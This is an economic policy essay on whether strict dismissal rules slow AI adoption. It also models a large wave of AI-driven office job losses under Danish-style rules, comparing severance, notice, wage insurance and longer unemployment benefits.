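In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), Canton compares AI use in a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms, mostly in Europe, with the OECD's scores for the strictness of collective dismissal rules. In countries that scored one point stricter, the share of firms using AI was about 9.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for productivity, industry, size, exports and access to skilled staff. Start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms. The use of cloud computing, which a firm can add without reorganising, was almost unrelated to dismissal rules.

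Digital security had as strong a negative link with dismissal rules as AI did, at 9.9 points, which does not fit the explanation because a company hardly needs to reorganise its staff to install security software. Perhaps countries with strict rules have less digitally advanced firms. The survey covers thousands of firms but has only one dismissal score per country, so any other difference between the countries could produce the same pattern.

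Firm size provides better evidence. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but it rises faster in countries with looser dismissal rules, and AI use among small firms differs much less between countries. Comparing large and small firms within each country removes national differences that affect all firms equally, but not those that matter mainly to large firms, such as access to capital markets.

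The Danish central bank's findings give another reason to doubt that dismissal rules slow AI adoption, because the firms it studied adjusted to AI without extra layoffs. If firms elsewhere can do the same, dismissal costs should not deter them much. Those costs could still matter to a manager who expects to need layoffs later or wants to be able to reverse a mistake.

### What happened with earlier technologies

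Research on robots and computers mostly supports the view that strict dismissal rules slow the adoption of risky technology, though they can also speed up the adoption of technology that saves labour. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that firms installed fewer industrial robots where the law protected workers more strongly.

Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind's *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* finds that innovative, high-risk industries were smaller in countries with strict dismissal rules. In its model, firms choose between a safe technology and a risky one that, much like the five AI projects, sometimes leaves them with too many workers. Strict rules discourage the risky choice. The paper concludes that this effect could explain a considerable part of Europe's productivity slowdown relative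 to the United States after 1995, when computers and the internet made firms' fortunes less predictable.

*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) found a different effect. It studied European reforms between 2000 and 2016 that sharply reduced protection for temporary workers. Among innovative firms, the share that introduced new products rose by 15% of its earlier level, and the share that specialised in improving their processes fell by 35%. Much of that process innovation had aimed to cut labour costs, and firms had less reason to invent ways of doing without temporary workers once they could hire them more freely.

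These findings are compatible if the two kinds of rule work differently. Protection for permanent staff makes it expensive to dismiss the people a robot would replace, while limits on temporary hiring make it expensive to add workers, so firms look to machines instead. With AI, both effects could occur at the same insurer, which might keep its existing clerks and buy software instead of hiring more.

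Strict dismissal rules can also encourage innovation. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) found that laws against unjust dismissal in American states led to more innovation and more new firms. Employees may put more effort into a risky idea when the company cannot dismiss them just as the idea starts to succeed.

### The unions' reply

TUAC (2025) argued that AI investment depends on competition between the United States and China, deep capital markets and long-term public spending, and pointed out that many countries with weak employment protection invest as little in AI as countries with strong protection. In its May 2026 brief, TUAC added that promising European firms struggle to grow because Europe's capital markets are fragmented and its venture capital industry is underdeveloped. It noted that earlier OECD work had given much the same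 explanation, and that many of the technologies behind AI came out of publicly funded research.

On building AI systems, this is more convincing than the OECD's single citation. The money goes to a few American companies with enormous investment budgets, and the cost of laying off engineers in Germany is a minor reason those companies are not German.

TUAC's comparison between countries proves less than TUAC claims, however. If countries with weak protection also invest little, loose rules are not enough to attract investment, but they could still help a country that also has capital and research. Coatanlem and Coste also have a fair answer to the argument about market fragmentation, because Danish, Swedish and Swiss companies face the same divided European market as German ones but spend far more on R&D relative to the size of their economies.

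TUAC goes too far in concluding that employment protection does not drive the technology gap at all, since the work on robots and risky industries suggests that it plays some part. The May brief does not discuss Canton's paper on adoption, which came out a month earlier.

The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. In the same chapter, the OECD advises governments to keep protection moderate and predictable, narrow the gap between permanent and temporary workers, and pair the rules with unemployment insurance and help into work. It also notes that job security can raise productivity by encouraging training. Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, the chapter's main authors, say in their 2025 blog post *Time for a regulatory reset* that they do not want deregulation across the board. TUAC mainly fears that governments will loosen dismissal rules without following through on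 the more expensive support for unemployed workers, as Italy did in 2012.

Dismissal rules probably slow AI adoption in large firms, but nobody has measured the effect well. Even if Canton's estimate is right, the cost so far looks modest. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised productivity by 4% in the firms that used it. If one extra point of strictness keeps 9.5% of firms from adopting AI, and those firms are of average size, national productivity is about 0.4% lower. For a worker on €36,000, that is roughly €140 a year. The cost would be higher if the firms kept from adopting are mainly large, and it will grow as AI becomes more capable.

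### When slower automation is better

Slower adoption does not always leave the economy worse off. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2022) studied what happens when workers need time to move out of a shrinking occupation. Suppose 1,000 clerks lose their jobs to software on the same day, and 200 suitable vacancies open each year. The average clerk waits two and a half years for a new job. If their employers spread the same change over five years, each clerk can leave at about the time a vacancy opens. Firms receive their savings later, but the economy loses less than the firms do, because the clerks keep working during time they would otherwise have spent unemployed.

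Companies have no reason to consider the harm to displaced workers when they choose how fast to automate. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend taxing automation temporarily and lowering the tax as workers find other jobs. A small tax costs the economy very little because it delays only the automation that was barely worth doing. Workers, however, benefit from each extra month they have to adjust. The same reasoning applies to sudden import competition.

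Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason for slowing automation. In their model, displaced workers are slow to find new work and cannot borrow much against future pay in the meantime. Most of the gains from automation come after these workers have moved to other jobs.

Suppose a faster rollout means €10,000 less income this year and €12,000 more in two years. A firm that can borrow at 3% values the later sum at about €11,300 and goes ahead. Someone who has run out of savings might need a 20% return to give up money now. To her the later sum is worth only about €8,300, so she would prefer a slower rollout. Because the firm makes the decision using its own interest rate, the economy automates too fast on efficiency grounds alone, even without any preference for helping the poor.

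Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation depends on workers being short of cash, so good unemployment benefits weaken it. They still found gains when social insurance was generous. That seems plausible for Denmark, where benefits are capped and do not make up for the lower wages many people earn in their next job.

### Whether dismissal rules are a good brake

Strict dismissal rules do slow some automation, but clumsily, partly because they can postpone job losses without spreading them out. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who would each stay five more years and cost €20,000 to dismiss. As long as software would save less than €4,000 a year per clerk, the insurer keeps them all. Once the saving passes €4,000, it has a reason to dismiss all 100 at once. In practice, clerks differ in age and length of service, so the dismissals would be spread out a little, with newer staff going first.

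Dismissal rules are also permanent, whereas the argument for slowing automation applies only while people are moving to new work. The rules cover every dismissal, including those at a start-up whose product failed, so they discourage risky new firms as well as the replacement of clerks with AI. And they don't discourage companies from using AI instead of hiring.

Some parts of dismissal law help workers through job loss better than others. Severance pay gives workers cash when they cannot borrow, and notice gives them time to look for a new job while they are still paid. Long court disputes and uncertain reinstatement provide neither. But the people least likely to have savings, such as young and temporary workers, receive the least severance.

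Insuring workers directly may be simpler. *Labor, Despite AI*, a set of conference slides by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, models an insurance fund for workers displaced by AI, paid for by a 0.7% tax on profits and data sales. In the model, the fund produces large gains and leads more people to retrain. The simulations are optimistic, since long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% even under extreme improvements in AI, largely because workers retrain.

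Bocquet (2026), in a note for the French government's council of economic advisers, is less sure that people can move so easily. In his model, when workers lack the right skills and also need time to find vacancies, the labour market adjusts slowly and unemployment rises temporarily, which greatly reduces the benefit of new technology. He suggests helping workers move faster, rather than slowing firms down, by aiming training and subsidies at "bridge occupations", jobs that people from a shrinking field can reach and that lead on to growing ones.

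If a government wants to slow AI adoption, a tax on automation would be hard to apply. Officials would have to decide which software replaces people and which helps them, and firms could claim that their layoffs had nothing to do with AI. A charge on all layoffs, like the one Blanchard and Tirole proposed, avoids that problem. A government could raise it while AI was spreading quickly and lower it afterwards, though some firms would respond by hiring even fewer people.

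## A large, fast wave of AI job loss worked through under each regime

Few workers in rich countries had lost their jobs to AI by late 2026. In June the OECD found no signs of widespread displacement when it compared industries, according to Lichtenberg's *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios* (2026), a Fortune article. In most economies, vacancies grew faster over the year to April in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries.

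A newer OECD survey covers more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives the main preliminary results. Of the employers already using AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut them, while 12% of other employers had made cuts. Among firms that linked their cuts to AI, 38% had frozen hiring, 28% had dismissed people and 31% had done both. Almost half of these firms said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. The OECD's own brief on the survey, *The employment impact of AI*, adds that the risk seems larger at big employers, whereas in Denmark the shortfall in hiring was at small firms.

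Young people are struggling in the job market, but AI may not be the main reason. The OECD found that unemployment among recent graduates had been rising relative to everyone else's since before the pandemic. It saw no sudden change in this trend, or in job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations, when firms began using language models heavily in 2023 and 2024. It calls this conclusion preliminary. Lichtenberg, however, notes that the unemployment rate of people aged 20 to 30 in AI-exposed roles rose by roughly 3 percentage points in 2025.

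### Forecasts from under 1% to one in five

At the low end of the forecasts, nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. The OECD (2026) projects that unemployment will stay near 4.9% through 2027. Managers have also overestimated the cuts before. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026.

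The investment bank Goldman Sachs is in the middle of the range. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). He had earlier put the number displaced at about 15 million Americans over a decade. That averages 125,000 a month, whereas American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, a month when layoffs were low. Even a large total might therefore be manageable if the job losses were spread evenly.

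Briggs doubts that the job loss would be spread evenly over time. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in past expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman expects one more year of few hires and few layoffs before AI's effects grow.

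The highest forecasts come from people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, though he has since stressed that people may do more of whatever AI cannot. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company's research institute, models three paths to 2030. AI raises American unemployment by 0.1 percentage points in the mildest path, while nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed in the most extreme. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts total unemployment at 4.6% in the middle path and nearly 12% in the most extreme. Anthropic does not say which path is most likely.

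### 150,000 office jobs in one year

Suppose a country has three million employees, about as many as Denmark, and 5% of them lose similar office jobs within a year. That is 150,000 people, or 12,500 a month, which is more than five times Goldman's average pace. A simple rule gives the effect on unemployment:

extra unemployment ≈ people losing jobs each month × average months out of work

If laid-off workers take four months to find work, 50,000 more people are unemployed at any time, or 1.7% of employees. If they take ten months, the figure is 125,000, or 4.2%. These are the levels the increase would approach if layoffs continued at the same rate. Because this wave stops after a year, the peak in the ten-month case would be nearer 90,000, but the total time out of work would be the same.

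The average time out of work depends largely on the number of openings. If 5,000 suitable jobs open each month and clerks fill them in the order in which they lost their jobs, 7,500 more clerks join the queue each month than leave it. By the end of the year 90,000 are waiting, and placing them all takes another 18 months. The average clerk waits nine months for an opening and takes another month to apply and start, which makes ten months out of work. If 12,500 suitable jobs opened each month, there would be no queue, and clerks would be out of work only for the month it takes to apply and start.

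The costs in the table follow Danish rules and rest on four assumptions:

- every clerk earned 40,000 kroner a month, had insurance and qualifies for the higher benefit in the first three months;
- time out of work starts when paid notice ends;
- each month out of work also costs the state 7,500 kroner in income tax;
- GDP is 3,000 billion kroner, close to Denmark's.

| Jobs lost in a year | Average time out of work | Extra unemployed | Benefits (billion kr) | Lost income tax (billion kr) | Total as a share of GDP |
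|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (5%) | 4 months | 50,000 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 150,000 (5%) | 10 months | 125,000 | 34.9 | 11.3 | 1.5% |
| 450,000 (15%) | 4 months | 150,000 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 2.0% |
| 450,000 (15%) | 10 months | 375,000 | 104.8 | 33.8 | 4.6% |

A state with Denmark's finances could afford the 5% wave. But only about seven in ten Danish workers have unemployment insurance. If the same share of the 150,000 clerks were insured, the benefit bill would be 30% lower, and about 45,000 clerks would have to live on savings, a partner's income or cash assistance.

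The employment service's capacity could be a tighter limit than the budget. Giving each displaced worker four interviews in the first six months would require up to 600,000 extra interviews, a quarter of the 2.4 million that Denmark held each year before its 2025 reform cut the service's funding. A 15% wave would require up to 1.8 million.

### The same wave under strict protection

Now suppose the country has strict dismissal rules and sets severance at 20 days' pay per year of service, Spain's rate for a justified economic dismissal. If the average clerk has ten years' service, the average clerk would get about 263,000 kroner, or six and a half months' pay, and employers would pay 39.5 billion kroner in total. The state would still owe any unemployment benefit the country provides.

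Severance depends on past service, not on how long someone is out of work. A clerk with ten years' service who finds a job in a month keeps the whole 263,000 kroner. A clerk with one year's service gets 26,000 kroner, even if she is unemployed for two years. Under the Danish rules, either clerk would receive between 220,000 and 233,000 kroner over ten months without work.

Severance at this level would not prevent many of the dismissals. If software saved an employer half of a clerk's pay, or 20,000 kroner a month, the saving would cover her severance in just over 13 months.

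Delay could help more. If consultation, notice and negotiation spread the same 150,000 dismissals over two years, the queue grows by only 1,250 people a month, and the average clerk is out of work for four months instead of ten. She spends on average six more months at her old employer and six fewer unemployed, but she starts her new job no sooner. Employers pay an extra 36 billion kroner in wages, while the state saves about 20 billion in benefits and avoids losing 7 billion in tax. Whether the country gains depends on what the clerks produce in those six months.

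This works only if the rules spread the dismissals out. If every employer waits six months and then dismisses everyone, the same queue forms six months later. Large German restructuring plans have taken years, but the procedures the law requires for a mass layoff usually take weeks.

Neither design copes well if job losses triple to 450,000. If there were still only 5,000 suitable openings a month, the average wait would rise from nine months to 39, and about seven in ten clerks would use up two years of Danish benefits before finding work. Spreading the dismissals over two years would cut the average wait only to 33 months. The ten-month row in the table therefore assumes that openings triple too. In reality, many clerks would take other kinds of work or stop looking. Severance would cost employers 118 billion kroner, almost 4% of GDP.

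### Why correlated losses are harder to insure

Insurance works best when people suffer losses independently. If each of three million workers had a separate 2% chance of losing a job each year, claims would average 60,000 a year and rarely differ from that by more than 500. If instead 1% lost their jobs in nine years out of ten and 11% in the tenth, the average would still be 2%, but the bad year would bring 330,000 claims, five and a half times what premiums cover. A private insurer would need huge reserves to survive that year. A state can borrow, which is a strong argument for public unemployment insurance, but it has to enter the bad year with room to borrow.

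The problem is worse if Goldman's finding about recessions holds, because firms that wait for a slump to replace clerks with software will lay them off just as other workers need benefits and tax revenue is already falling.

Outside a slump, an AI wave could raise output while eliminating jobs. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. For every 100 of income without AI, workers would have received 60 and owners 40. With AI, workers receive about 59 and owners about 73. A government that pays for benefits mainly by taxing wages would therefore have no extra revenue to meet a steep rise in claims. The country as a whole would be much richer, so its ability to pay for the benefits would depend on whom it taxed.

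Severance has a different weakness, which is that workers may lose it if their employer goes bankrupt. A profitable insurer that automates its claims can pay, but a call-centre company whose clients have all switched to AI may go bankrupt owing severance to its whole staff. EU countries must have a guarantee fund for unpaid wages, but national law determines whether it covers severance and how much it pays. Austria largely solved this problem in 2003, when employers began paying 1.53% of wages into a severance account for each new employee. The worker keeps the money if the firm fails, but firms pay no more when they lay people off, so the scheme doesn't discourage layoffs.

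Retraining also works less well when thousands of people need it at once. A caseworker can send one clerk on a bookkeeping course and reasonably expect the clerk to find work, but if 20,000 clerks took the course, many would be left looking for bookkeeping jobs, and AI may be taking over bookkeeping as well. Employment services would have to direct people to many occupations and judge which of them will last, which nobody can do reliably while AI is improving this fast. The OECD argues that national retraining schemes tend to disappoint, partly because they assume that people can and will move to where the jobs are. It prefers regional forecasts of which skills local employers will need.

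### What happened to workers in earlier shocks

In an OECD study of regional shocks, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues linked worker and employer records from 2000 to 2022 in 14 countries, including Denmark and Sweden. They compared regions more and less exposed to competition from Chinese and eastern European imports. In Western Europe, a region with clearly above-average exposure lost about one in ten of its manufacturing jobs. Job growth in other industries eventually more than made up for the loss, but many displaced workers never moved into the new jobs.

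The new jobs went mostly to young people and, in Western Europe, migrants, rather than to the people who had lost the old ones. Moves from manufacturing to other industries explained only 12% of the fall in manufacturing employment in Western Europe and 14% in the United States, and moves between regions explained about as little. Older workers left manufacturing, often for good.

The same study looked at digital technology in the 2010s, before language models. Regions whose industries were more exposed to it gained jobs overall but lost routine manual ones. People who left those jobs ended up out of work rather than moving to other regions.

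Office workers might do better, because they tend to live in cities with many employers and have more education. But in this scenario their whole occupation shrinks, which is harder to escape than a local factory closure.

Germany was the exception. Its exposed regions did not lose routine manual jobs, possibly because firms moved workers into other roles. Barreto and colleagues suggest that vocational training, internal careers and cooperation between unions and employers made this easier. This gives some support to rules that require employers to look for another post for a worker before dismissing them. But Barreto and colleagues also cite research on robots in Germany which found that existing workers stayed on in new roles, while the burden fell mostly on people entering the labour market.

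### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, separated layoffs from lost hiring in a computer simulation with 300 workers and 25 firms. AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. A firm replaces an existing worker when

(worker's pay − cost of AI) × 12 periods > cost of dismissal

If AI costs 70% of a worker's pay, the firm saves 0.3 × 12, or 3.6, periods' pay by replacing her. If a period is a month, the OECD's average notice and severance would not protect a worker with four years' service, who gets 2.4 months' pay, but would protect one with twenty years' service, who gets about 6.4.

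With AI in the market, 12.2 fewer people had jobs. When Fofanah made dismissal so expensive that no firm replaced anyone, employment still fell by 5.0, because AI filled openings that people would otherwise have taken. Strict protection therefore prevented the 7.2 job losses that came from layoffs, about 60% of the total.

The outcome depended most on demand elasticity, which measures how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper. When a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.5%, AI increased unemployment by 7.2 points, and reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 lost jobs. When the same cut raised sales by 2%, unemployment rose by 4.1 points. When it raised sales by 4% or more, firms expanded so much that unemployment rose by less than one point.

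Claims clerks are badly placed, because drivers buy one policy per car even if premiums fall, so sales of car insurance would hardly grow. The model cannot represent such an industry, because it assumes that a 1% price cut always raises sales by more than 1%. Software workers may be better placed, since companies tend to want more software as it gets cheaper.

Fofanah presents the results as an illustration of a mechanism, not as estimates for real markets. In the model, wages are fixed, nobody retrains, and about 28% of workers are unemployed even without AI. Oddly, AI does the most harm when it costs as much as a person, because firms then have no reason to expand and AI applicants still win many of the openings. This result depends on AI applying for jobs without pause, which poorly describes how a firm such as an insurer buys software. The split between layoffs and hiring is more believable,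 since Bonin and colleagues found that Danish firms adjusted to AI almost entirely by hiring less.

### Longer notice

Three extra months of notice for all 150,000 clerks would cost employers 18 billion kroner. Danish office staff already get up to six months, so the change would matter more for manual workers and for countries with short notice periods. In the queue example, notice lets clerks wait on full pay and gives the employment service time to see how many people are coming, though it creates no openings. Employers should have to report which occupations they are cutting as well as how many jobs, so that the service can see early when several insurers are shedding the same kind of worker. A firm close to bankruptcy may not be able to pay for long notice, just as it may not be able to pay severance.

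### Wage insurance

Neither notice nor unemployment benefits make up for the lower pay that many displaced workers earn for years afterwards. Wage insurance pays part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one.

The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. If the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, the scheme covered half of the gap between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The paper estimates that the scheme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefit payments.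 The wider programme that included it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

Suppose a clerk who earned 40,000 kroner a month takes a job at 32,000. Under the American formula, without its caps, she would get 4,000 kroner a month, or 96,000 over two years. That is less than four and a half months of ordinary Danish unemployment benefit, so the state would break even if the top-up brought her back to work that much sooner. Paying it to all 150,000 clerks would cost 14.4 billion kroner.

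When many workers in the same occupation lose their jobs at once, wage insurance suits them better than most help with job search, because it makes jobs in other occupations more attractive. But the American evidence comes from older workers in a labour market where most other people were not looking for the same jobs. If vacancies are scarce, a clerk who returns to work sooner may take a job that someone else would have got. Employers might also offer lower wages if they know the state will cover half the gap between a worker's old and new pay, and the worker bears the whole loss when the payments end after two years.

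### Benefits for people entering the labour market

Support that starts with a dismissal doesn't reach young people whom firms never hire. Human Resources Director's *Global skill shortages persist as youth unemployment climbs* (2026), a trade-press report, finds that jobless rates for young adults are at their highest in a decade in 18 countries. Denmark pays graduates benefits for one year, and most countries do less.

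A second year of benefits at the rate for a young graduate without children would cost about 130,000 kroner per person, and would help pay the rent but provide no work experience. The same money would cover more than a third of a year's wages in a first job at 30,000 kroner a month, so a hiring subsidy is probably better value where employers have useful work to offer, although some of it would go to firms that would have hired anyway. People no firm hires would still need benefits, and the case for benefits is strongest in countries with strict employment protection, because the rules there favour people who already have jobs.

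### Benefits that last longer when unemployment rises

Canada pays unemployment benefits for longer in regions with higher unemployment. American states add 13 or 20 weeks when their unemployment passes set thresholds, and after 2008 Congress extended the total to as much as 99 weeks. Denmark's two-year limit does not rise with unemployment.

In the 5% scenario, the last clerks in the queue wait about 18 months, so the Danish limit on benefits would be long enough. In the 15% scenario, most of them would run out of benefits before their wait ended. Extending benefits by a year would cost about 264,000 kroner for each person who used the full year. Jonassen's study of the Danish benefit cut suggests that the usual objection, that people search less hard when benefits last longer, matters little in a weak job market.

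Under an automatic rule, unlike an emergency law, workers know in advance that they are covered, and politicians do not have to guess when a slump will end, as Denmark's parliament did in 2010. But a trigger based on national unemployment could miss an AI wave. The 5% shock with four-month spells adds only 1.7 points to the national rate, even though claims clerks could be facing the worst job market of their careers. Danish insurance funds have records of their members' occupations and how long they have been out of work, so the trigger could use unemployment within an occupation instead. It would need a minimum number of people, so that a few layoffs in a tiny profession would not set it off, and an end date, so that clerks would not keep waiting for jobs that are not coming back.
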